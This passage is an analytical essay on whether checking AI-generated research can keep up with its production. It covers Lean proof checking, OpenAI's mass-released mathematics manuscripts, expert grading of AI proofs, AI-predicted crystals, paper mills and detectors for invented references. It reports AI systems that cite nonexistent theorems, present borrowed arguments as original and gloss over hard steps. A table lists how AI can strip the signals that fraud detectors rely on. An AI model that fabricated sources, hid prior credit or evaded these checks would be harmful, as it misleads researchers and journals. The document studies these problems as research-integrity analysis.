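The second row is probably already out of date because models have improved. GPT-5.4 Pro, released only months after DeepMind's test, solved a problem that specialists had failed to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI released over 700 proofs at once, and Epoch AI says they solved many of the Erdős problems in its benchmark. An amateur using a current model on a clearly stated problem may now be right much more often than the table suggests.

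The base rate of correct claims may not keep rising. As models solve the easier problems, the ones left are harder, and amateurs who keep trying will fail more often. The remaining wrong proofs may also take longer to refute. Landau's students could find the first mistake in a confused proof, but they would have struggled with one whose only error was a subtle step on page 90.

In physics, an author could learn from a better model that their theory makes no testable prediction. But an author who wants encouragement can ignore this or ask again, and testing even a well-formulated theory may require an experiment that nobody has done.

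Where claims are quick to test, volume matters as much as quality. At four reports a week, more than half would have to identify genuine vulnerabilities for curl's developers to handle fewer non-vulnerability reports than they did in 2025.

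## Is checking cheaper than producing? Proofs and laboratory claims

curl's developers can test most security reports in a few hours. A claim about a drug can take years to test, even if a chatbot wrote it in minutes. Whether checking can keep up with AI therefore depends heavily on the field. Mathematics has the best prospects, because a computer can do much of the checking.

### How Lean checks a proof

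Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. This line is a complete theorem in it:

`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The statement, before `:=`, is that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for any two natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The proof, after `:=`, applies `Nat.add_comm`, a theorem from Lean's library, to *a* and *b*.

Lean's kernel, a small program that gives the final accept-or-reject result, works out what the proof establishes and compares that with the statement. Here they match. If the author had typed `Nat.add_comm b a`, the proof would have established *b* + *a* = *a* + *b*, and the kernel would have rejected it because the two sides are the wrong way round. The kernel checks the library theorem's own proof in the same way, and so on down to definitions and a few axioms.

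A longer proof needs more of these comparisons, but none of them requires judgement. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The proof has more than 13 million lines, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), but nobody has to read them to know that the theorem follows. The Göttingen Academy waited two years before it accepted Andrew Wiles's written proof.

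The kernel also checks every proof the same way, regardless of who or what wrote it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a language model as a tireless but fallible source of candidate proofs. Nobody needs to trust the model, because the kernel rejects its mistakes.

Authors can still cheat or fool themselves, because Lean lets them write `sorry` in place of a missing step or add an axiom that assumes what they want to prove. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, guards against this when members of the public submit proofs. Its software takes the theorem from its own stored copy, so an author can't change the statement. It permits only Lean's three standard axioms and runs each check on a fresh system with no network connection. A successful check still doesn't change the problem's listed status.

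### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean also accepts this theorem:

`theorem odd_looking : (1 : Nat) - 2 = 0 := rfl`

Here `rfl` tells Lean to confirm that both sides compute to the same value. They do, because natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean's subtraction on them stops at 0. Someone who forgets this while translating a conjecture into Lean may end up with a much easier problem than the original, and the kernel will accept a proof of it.

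Experts make such mistakes fairly often. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal that mathematicians translated into Lean by hand and then reviewed. The team then used AI models to look for discrepancies and found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In another seven cases, the translation was faithful, but the published theorem was false as printed because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. A larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements has had 511 corrections of this kind.

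Software can help find these errors but can't rule them out, as *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains. A program can compare two formal statements, but the original question is in ordinary language. Someone would have to translate it into a formal statement, and then someone would have to check the translation. Eventually a person has to judge whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean.

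That judgement usually takes much less work than reading the proof. One of OpenAI's proofs from October 2026, on the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long, while its formal statement is nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. The difference is smaller in subjects the library doesn't cover, because the author has to write new definitions and an expert has to read those too.

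*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a computer science paper, illustrates the work that a careful author still has to do. AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean version. The author chose the questions, read the main text in full, reviewed the proofs in the appendix and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. Some of the formal proofs assume results from earlier papers that nobody has formalised, so an error in one of those results could still make a conclusion wrong.

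### Ten results in August 2026

A proof can be correct and formally stated without being original. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. One lowered the known limit on how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very high dimension. Another showed that some groups (the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry) are "non-sofic", meaning that simpler groups can't approximate them in a particular way.

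OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten results at roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. Each result came with a Lean certificate, a formal proof that anyone can check by computer.

Specialists spent the following days reading the nearly 250-page paper, and some were angry about missing credit for earlier work. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016. The paper presented the argument as original. The main step of the non-sofic proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade,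 and it later changed the wording.

Miller called this research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, instead blamed OpenAI's publicity and thought the company's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work in the paper. The Lean certificates couldn't have revealed the problem, because a borrowed argument is as valid as an original one, so someone who knew the literature had to notice it.

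### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. It had given a model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026).

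Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) assessed the results four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the price per solved problem would be about eleven times higher, but still less than a few months of a mathematician's salary.

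About 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, leaving about 216 groups whose main claims someone has to check by reading. By 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

A single sign error caused all three withdrawals. It invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on that paper's construction (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Other papers in the release also depend on each other. For example, the 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the release. If each of these three papers had an independent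 5% chance of a fatal error, the final result would have a 14% chance of failing.

Later checks cover only parts of the release or of OpenAI's other work:

| Source | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leech and colleagues, 10 October | OpenAI's own log of changes | 3 withdrawn, 14 repaired |
| *What the Machine Invented* (2026) | 38 of the 372 groups | 19 labelled as having a formal proof of the main result; the review didn't run the Lean files |
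| *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) | 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems | A nontrivial mistake in every one, but the main conclusions survived revision |

These figures don't give an error rate for the release. The known withdrawals are a minimum because they reflect only errors that someone has found. The 11 preprints are also not a random sample, and a theorem can be true even if its written proof is flawed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OpenAI's internal review had missed all of those mistakes. An AI checker found them and experts then confirmed them, much as happened with the flaw in Guan and Yogev's cryptography proof.

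### What it cost to grade 39 proofs

The October manuscripts without formal proofs need human readers, and an experiment in June 2026 gives the best idea of how much reading that takes. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI on research problems they have solved but not published. Its first round, in February, had no formal grading, and Scientific American reported that experts quickly began to question answers that had looked credible. OpenAI thought at least five of its ten answers were probably right, but acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

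For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems. One system failed to answer one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions of up to 12 pages. The organisers gave the solutions random animal names to hide which system had written them. They then brought about 30 specialists to Harvard for two days, and at least two of them examined each solution.

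The referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. The first two verdicts counted as a pass. The organisers told referees who weren't sure whether an error was minor to ask themselves whether they would trust another expert's correction without checking it.

| System | Solutions | Passed | Cost of running the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
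| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 10 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 10 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 10 | 1 | $1,014 |
| All | 39 | 17 | $9,116 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. (Liam Price, the amateur who solved Erdős problem 1196, was on the ProofCouncil team.)

Abouzaid and colleagues say they gave each referee "modest" research funding, but the referees' time was the larger cost. If 30 people each worked two eight-hour days, they would have spent 480 hours, or about 12 hours per solution. At $100 an hour, checking a solution would have cost about $1,200, compared with $12 to produce one with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and $480 with the most expensive system.

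The referees also had to read 22 failures to find the 17 passes, so they spent about 28 hours per good proof. Some failures were quick to reject, such as one that relied on a nonexistent theorem and attributed it to a paper by the person who had set the problem. Others took a lot of thought. One solution presented its hardest step as a known fact and gave two citations, neither of which supported it. The referees thought the fact was probably true, worked on proving it for a long time, and still disagreed about whether to reject the solution. They also noticed that the AI systems generally wrote out the routine parts in detail and skimmed over the hardest steps.

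Reading OpenAI's 722 manuscripts at 12 hours each would take one person almost five years of full-time work, and probably longer, since many are much longer than 12 pages. Journals usually take six months or more to referee a proof, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

A pass did not mean that a solution was fit to publish. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by closely following a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of them even reused his labels without citing the paper. All three passed because the organisers had told referees not to fail a correct solution for bad citations. Abouzaid and colleagues say a human who submitted such a solution would have been flagged for plagiarism.

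### Five experts and a quantum theory

An important result can get much more attention. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the result is half of a problem with a million-dollar prize. Five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they also criticise OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work the proof relies on.

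Lean had already checked the steps, but its kernel cannot determine whether a set of formal definitions describes the theory that physicists mean by "Yang–Mills", or whose ideas the proof uses. Fields can convene a committee for a result this famous, but they couldn't convene 372 committees.

### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton argued, with Alan Perlis, that people come to trust a theorem through a social process in which other mathematicians read, criticise, simplify and use it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply that argument to OpenAI's October release, which they call industrial pollution. They object to relying on Lean for three reasons, which they call specification, regress and utility.

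The specification objection is that a formal statement can be wrong. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Euler's formula, which states that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. This is true of a cube, but the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians took about a century to settle on a definition that excluded such cases. If an AI system chooses the definitions, it may prove a trivial version of the problem. The 11 faulty translations out of 50 support this worry. But people can find and fix such errors, and DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems. Fermat's Last Theorem is interesting, and a formal proof of it exists.

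The regress objection is that Lean is itself software, so it needs checking too. In the summer of 2026, people found several bugs in Lean that let false proofs through. One of these proofs was a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. An independent checker called Nanoda also missed the errors. Such errors matter more in Lean than in ordinary mathematics because any statement follows from a contradiction, so a single false theorem in a shared library could be used to "prove" anything.

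The best reply to this objection is that errors in a checker are unusually easy to clean up. After fixing a bug, programmers can run the old proofs through the corrected kernel and see which ones fail. Nobody can referee the last century of papers again whenever someone finds a kind of mistake that referees overlook. The Nanoda case does show that a second checker is less useful if it shares the first one's design, for the same reason that two similar AI reviewers are less useful than two different ones.

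The utility objection is that an unreadable proof is nearly useless even if it is right, because mathematicians want ideas they can use elsewhere. DeMillo and Lipton write that a machine-checked proof conveys one bit of information, verified or not verified. How useful that bit is depends on the theorem. Many published results assume something unproved about the zeta function, and Leech and colleagues expect OpenAI's 199-page proof to make many of them unconditional. Mathematicians can also learn from AI proofs. OpenAI lists five papers by other researchers that build on its May 2026 disproof of an Erdős conjecture. The objection is much stronger for minor results, because few people would spend time extracting ideas from their proofs.

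*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* accepts half of the 1979 argument. It agrees that acceptance is a social process, but holds that mathematicians now trust the kernel to check whether a proof is valid and argue about whether the formal statement is the right one. That seems to fit the October release, where the unresolved questions concerned the formal statements, the credits and the results that had no formal proof.

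DeMillo and Lipton also propose a test in which an AI company chooses one result and sends someone to an American Mathematical Society meeting to explain it, defend its definitions and answer questions. The society accepts nearly all reasonable proposals for talks, and screens out mainly unintelligible papers and attempts at things like trisecting an angle. If the result turned out to be nonsense, the speaker's reputation would suffer.

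A talk wouldn't replace Lean, because an audience can't verify a 199-page proof during one. But it would test whether anyone on the author's side understands the result, which Lean can't do. It would also suit amateurs, because they would need to understand the result but not hold a university post. A talk takes up the audience's time too, so this could work for one result from each author but not for hundreds.

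### Predicted crystals

Chemists have no equivalent of Lean. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. The paper, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), describes how a neural network estimated the energy of candidate structures and a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics checked the promising ones. A structure counted as stable if no combination of other known compounds with the same atoms had lower energy. About 381,000 still counted as stable after the team also compared the new structures with each other.

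Laboratories had already independently made 736 of these predicted compounds, or about 0.2%. The matches are evidence that the method can predict real materials. But chemists had chosen those 736 because they expected to be able to make them, so the matches are weak evidence about the other 99.8%.

Two materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri, reviewed the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were close relatives of known compounds. Others contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, so they are unlikely to be used in batteries.

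In a separate project, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make some predicted materials, which it chose using stability data from DeepMind and a public database. Its team originally reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials.

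The main problem was disorder. The calculations placed two metals in a crystal at separate, regularly repeating positions, but in many real crystals they are mixed at random over the same positions. About two-thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. The robots made the samples quickly, but it took specialists to identify them.

Even a robotic laboratory is slow compared with the software. At 58 targets every 17 days, the A-Lab would need about 300 years to try each of the 381,000 predictions once. A failed attempt would be only weak evidence against a prediction, because the recipe might have been wrong.

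Later work has also produced many predictions and few tests. In 2025 Microsoft reported making, as a demonstration, one material designed by MatterGen, its model for designing materials with chosen properties. The measured stiffness was within 20% of the target. That is a useful result for one compound, but estimating how often the designs work would take many more such tests.

### How the fields compare

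Checking takes the least work when the claim contains its own evidence, as a formal proof does. Code comes close because a developer can run a program to see whether a reported fault occurs. Showing that a program has no faults is much harder and takes a formal proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* warns that such a proof can't catch a mistake in the specification, the formal description of what the program should do.

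Software can rerun a data analysis in minutes, but that only confirms the calculations. A decisive check often needs new data, and detecting a small effect takes a lot of it. When a large team replicated social and behavioural studies, the median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, a study needs about 125 people. For 0.10, it needs about 780.

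Medical claims can take even more work to check. Suppose a chatbot finds a pattern in hospital records suggesting that a cheap drug cuts deaths from 10% to 8%. A trial would need about 6,400 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Researchers would have to recruit and treat them, then wait for the results.

The costs in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Claim | Decisive check | Cost of one check | Cheaper than producing the claim with AI? |
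|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run it through Lean, then have an expert read the statement | Computing time, plus minutes to days of reading | Usually |
| Written proof | Specialists follow the whole argument | About 12 expert hours for a short proof, months for a long one | No, judging by First Proof |
| Code | Reproduce the reported fault, or prove that the program meets its specification | Hours for a fault, much more for a proof | Often, for a fault |
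| Data analysis | Rerun the code, then test the finding on new data | Minutes to rerun, weeks to years for new data | Only the rerun |
| Laboratory result | Another laboratory makes or measures the same thing | Days to months, plus materials and expert analysis | No |
| Clinical or social finding | A randomised trial or a large replication | Months to years, with hundreds or thousands of people | No, by a wide margin |

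## Can fabricated and mass-produced papers be detected in volume?

Software can search thousands of papers in a day for signs of fabrication, whereas a trial that settles a medical claim can take years. Journals and volunteer investigators use these searches to find papers produced by paper mills. Mills made plausible papers cheap to produce before chatbots existed, so their history is good evidence of what happens to journals when authors can skip the research.

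### How a paper mill works

*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes how paper mills work. They write papers from templates, changing only details such as the gene or tumour in ready-made sentences, and add invented measurements and edited or reused images. They sell the papers to researchers who need publications, so people who have never worked together can appear as co-authors. The price can depend on the journal's impact factor.

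Paper mills sometimes send one manuscript to several journals at once, which journals forbid. If each journal has a 10% chance of accepting it, sending it to ten gives a 65% chance that at least one will. It also means ten editors have to read the same paper. Some mills may also bribe editors.

The best-known case is Hindawi, a publisher that Wiley had bought. Over two years, Wiley closed 19 journals and retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill articles that editors had accepted. Scancar and colleagues cite reports that mills account for 2% to 46% of a journal's submissions. They put the number of suspected mill papers published in the past 20 years at more than 400,000.

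### Strange phrases and reused images

One simple method is to search for phrases that no researcher would write. Some authors copied published text and ran it through software that swapped words for synonyms, so that plagiarism checkers wouldn't recognise it. The software also swapped technical terms, turning "breast cancer" into "bosom peril". Investigators call these "tortured phrases", and a website called the Problematic Paper Screener searches the literature for known examples.

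Honest authors almost never write such phrases, so the search raises few false alarms. But it finds only phrases already on the list, and a modern chatbot can paraphrase copied text without garbling the terms.

*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used the Screener's data to examine nearly 20,000 conferences run by the engineering society IEEE. In 183 of them, tortured phrases were more common than chance could explain. At least seven conference series had this problem every year they ran, which suggests that the same organisers kept letting such papers in.

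Reused images can also reveal a paper mill. A photograph of stained cells records one experiment, so it can't honestly illustrate different experiments in two papers. Readers report duplicates on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. Richardson and colleagues used these reports to link papers that shared an image, and found a network of 2,213 papers in 20 separate clusters, the largest with 622. Papers in the same part of a cluster tended to come out at about the same time and from the same few publishers, as if a mill had placed them in batches.

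Journals had retracted only 34.1% of these papers, even though anyone could compare the pictures.

### Editors and brokers

PLOS ONE names the editor who handled each paper. By November 2023 it had published 276,956 papers and retracted 702, about one in 400. At that rate, an editor who accepted 100 papers would have about 0.25 retractions on average, so one with ten would stand out. Richardson and colleagues tested whether each of the 18,329 editors had more retractions than expected, allowing for differences between years and for the number of editors tested. They ran a similar test for papers with PubPeer comments and looked for authors whose papers went unusually often to the flagged editors.

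The 45 PLOS ONE editors identified as suspicious had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of the retracted ones. About 5.9% of the papers they accepted were later retracted, compared with 0.18% for all other editors. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted.

This method doesn't use the papers' content, so better writing can't defeat it. But it works only after a journal has caught some bad papers, and most journals don't publish their editors' names in a form researchers can analyse. The statistical threshold also allows about one in 20 flags to be wrong, so a journal would still have to investigate each flagged editor.

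Mills adapt when an index removes a journal. Richardson and colleagues followed ARDA, a company that listed journals in which it could guarantee publication. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus, a database many universities use to decide which journals count, later removed a third of its journals that ARDA had listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. ARDA dropped some of the removed journals and added new ones. Richardson estimates in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* that fewer than 10% of mill papers will ever be in a journal that an index has removed.

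### How fast suspected mill papers are growing

Richardson and colleagues also compared growth rates. The last two columns below are calculated from their doubling times, and the six-year figures assume steady growth.

| | Doubling time | Growth a year | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 59% | 16-fold |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 23% | 3.5-fold |
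| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 21% | 3.2-fold |
| All papers | 15 years | 5% | 1.3-fold |

At these rates, the number of suspected mill papers for each retracted paper doubles about every 2.75 years.

But the top row counts only papers that somebody has caught. Experts had compiled a list of 32,786, so part of the growth could come from investigators looking harder. Richardson and colleagues accept that fraud may always have been common and is only now being found. The data also end in early 2024, so the growth mostly came before mills had good chatbots.

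Nobody knows the true total. According to The New York Times (2025), the team estimated that there may be 100 times as many mill papers as it had identified. That would be about 3.3 million, eight times Scancar and colleagues' figure.

### A text classifier for cancer papers

Scancar and colleagues tried to recognise the mills' templates by training BERT, a small language model, on titles and abstracts. They used 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as mill products and the same number of papers that they assumed were genuine. Most of the second group came from leading journals or from institutions in Taiwan and the Nordic countries. The model estimates the probability that each sentence came from a mill, and a paper's score is the average.

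In two tests on new papers, the model caught 87% of the mill papers. It wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine papers in one test (12 of 275) and about 1% in the other (27 of 3,100). It also flagged 72% of 873 cancer papers that other researchers had reported for problems with gene sequences or cell lines. The model read only titles and abstracts and had no information about those problems, so it seems to be detecting more than a writing style.

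The team then ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. The flagged share of each year's papers rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. Even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the share passed 10% in 2022.

Scancar and colleagues stress that a flag is not proof. They calculate that if mills write 10% of cancer papers, around 30% of the flags are wrong. That calculation uses the 4% false-alarm rate, but with those figures the model would have flagged 12.3% of the papers, and it actually flagged 9.87%. If the false-alarm rate is 4%, the actual figure implies that mills wrote about 7% of the papers and that about 38% of the flags are wrong. If the rate is 1%, it implies that mills wrote about 10% of the papers and that about 9% of the flags are wrong. These estimates put the number of genuine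 papers flagged between 24,000 and 98,000.

The model flagged 1% of papers from the early 2000s, when mills were rare, which supports the lower rate. But the "genuine" test papers came mainly from elite journals and Nordic institutions, and a routine study from a small laboratory may look much more like a mill's template. The tests also included few genuine papers from Chinese institutions, and the model flagged 36% of cancer papers from those institutions. Scancar and colleagues find it reassuring that 90% of the mill papers the model missed had first authors in China. This shows that the model doesn't flag every paper from China, but it is weak evidence of how often the model flags genuine ones.

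### What a false alarm means for an honest author

A flag's reliability depends on how many mill papers a journal receives. This table uses the classifier's test results and the reported range of mill submissions.

| Share of 1,000 submissions from mills | Mill papers flagged | Honest papers flagged, at a 4% / 1% rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | 39 / 10 | 69% / 36% |
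| 10% | 87 | 36 / 9 | 29% / 9% |
| 46% | 400 | 22 / 5 | 5% / 1% |

At the 4% rate, a journal that gets few mill papers would reject more than twice as many honest papers as fake ones if it relied on the flag alone. An honest author who sent ten papers to such journals would have a 34% chance of at least one flag, or 10% at the lower rate. Those chances assume that each flag is independent, but an author whose normal style resembles a template might be flagged nearly every time.

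A second, unrelated check would help. Suppose an image check catches 60% of mill papers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. At the 4% rate, if the journal in the first row acted only on papers that failed both checks, it would stop about ten mill papers and two honest ones, and the other ten mill papers would get through.

Three journals are trying the model on their submissions. Staff make every decision and don't reject papers because of the score alone. The journals don't tell authors when the model flags their papers, so that paper mills can't learn how to avoid being flagged. An honest author whose paper is flagged therefore has no chance to respond.

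### Invented references

Language models sometimes make up sources with plausible titles. This is one of the easiest errors to check, because it only requires finding out whether the cited work exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical papers.

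Software extracted each reference's title and searched for it in two large databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. The team then used a language model to remove non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched, and searched Google Scholar for those.

Some real works still had no match, because of formatting problems or because no database listed them. The unmatched share had been stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the excess as invented. For example, if 1% of references had no match before chatbots and 1.4% have none now, they would count about 0.4% as invented, but the method can't identify which ones.

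| August 2025 | Share of references invented | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, the total for 2025 was 146,932. Almost two-thirds of the August figure comes from journal articles in PubMed Central, so this is not mainly a problem with preprints.

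Other changes in what people cite might explain some of the excess. But invented references were more common in arXiv fields where more abstracts look AI-written, and in individual papers with more signs of AI writing, so chatbots are the most likely cause.

Estimates based on individual references are much lower. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a Lancet study by Topaz and colleagues, who checked about 97 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones, or about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is about one in 370. Topaz and colleagues included earlier years, when fabricated references were rarer, and checked only references with an identifying number, which a fabricated source may lack.

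Judging individual references also takes a lot of human work. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, reports that researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed that 30 were invented. They were deliberately cautious, so they may have cleared a few fakes. Still, a conference that rejected papers based on the original list would have accused many honest authors.

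Few papers contain mostly invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. This pattern is more consistent with authors accepting some of a chatbot's suggestions without looking them up than with mills fabricating whole papers.

Existing filters miss most invented references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of invented references still got through. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Even specialists in language technology miss them. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented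 reference at three of that field's main conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

An invented reference shows that the authors didn't check their reference list, even if the paper's result is correct. arXiv now bans authors for a year over such evidence, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

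### Formulaic papers with real data

Many mass-produced papers contain no fabrication. The US health survey NHANES, for example, publishes interview and examination results from around 10,000 people every two years. The latest round has over 700 variables, and free software loads them straight into statistical programs. An author can choose one factor and one illness, run a standard analysis and write up the result.

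Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 formulaic papers. Journals published an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

Each analysis may be correct by itself, but running so many makes chance findings likely. If someone tested 700 factors unrelated to depression, about 35 would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance (a *p*-value below 0.05). A reader who sees one of those 35 results in a paper doesn't see the 665 tests that missed the threshold.

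Suchak and colleagues took 28 papers that each linked a factor to depression and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are more tests. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/28 (about 3.93), and divides by its rank. The paper on muscle mass had a *p*-value of 0.008 and ranked 15th, so its corrected value was 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 / 15, or 0.059, just above the 0.05 threshold. Only 13 of the 28 findings were still significant, though the other 15 aren't necessarily false. The correction counts only published tests, so it is too lenient if researchers ran others and didn't report them.

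Authors also chose which years of data to use. Of 14 papers about one blood marker of inflammation, ten used only some of the available years. Suchak and colleagues don't claim that any individual paper came from a paper mill.

The Global Burden of Disease study is even easier to mine, because it already contains estimates of illness and death for hundreds of diseases in about 200 countries. With 300 diseases and 200 countries, there are 60,000 possible papers, each about one disease in one country. Peter Degen traced a recent wave of them after he and his colleagues noticed that one of their statistical papers was getting unusually many citations from papers using the database.

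*Paper mill or paper mine?* examined 713 papers in full and compared the figures in 180. It concluded that no single mill was behind the wave of papers. Many of the papers' authors seemed to be working independently with the same tools, possibly including software from a company in Guangzhou that helps customers produce papers from public databases. But more than 99% of them hadn't shared their code, so the study couldn't determine which tools each had used.

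Hundreds of similar papers might come from one mill or from hundreds of people using the same software, which is a problem for detectors that look for a common source. The people using the software may have broken no rule. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* raises the question of how far republished extracts from the Global Burden of Disease study count as original work.

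Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, found signs of exploitation in nine of 36 health datasets, including these two. Researchers published 23,005 papers using the nine datasets in 2025, about twice as many as the earlier trend predicted. Some of the excess is probably good research that AI tools made easier, but the count doesn't distinguish it from the rest.

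Journals could detect repetition, even in reworded papers, by comparing their claims. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* reports a search that found 411 NHANES papers testing the same factor against the same illness as another paper, with 12 published in 2022 and 198 in 2024. A second paper on the same question can still be useful if it uses new data, so an editor has to check what each one adds.

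### Does detection keep pace?

AI can remove most of the signs that these methods rely on.

| Method | What gives a paper away | How AI can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Tortured phrases | Garbled technical terms | Paraphrase the text properly |
| Image comparison | The same picture in two papers | Generate a new picture for each paper |
| Text classifier | Wording from older templates | Write each abstract from scratch |
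| Reference check | Sources that don't exist | Look up every source before submitting |
| Editor and author networks | Retractions that cluster around a few people | Hard to remove, because the pattern comes from how mills place papers |
| Claim matching | The same factor and illness in several papers | Choose a pair that nobody has published |

A classifier is also always out of date, because it learns from papers that journals have already retracted. If retraction takes three years and mill output keeps doubling every 1.5 years, three-quarters of all the mill papers ever published will be newer than any the classifier learned from.

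The share of cancer papers that Scancar and colleagues' model flagged stopped rising after 2022. They suggest that publishers may be succeeding against paper mills, that the mills may have moved to new AI-written templates that the model doesn't recognise, or that PubMed hadn't yet listed all the recent papers. The first two explanations fit the same curve but imply opposite trends in fraud. Investigators could tell them apart by checking the raw data behind a random sample of recent papers that the model didn't flag.

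The databases that reference checkers rely on are also becoming less reliable. Once several papers have cited an invented source, Google Scholar may list it as if it existed. Zhao and colleagues count a reference as real if Google Scholar shows consistent citations of the same title in several papers, so an invented source cited that way would pass their test.

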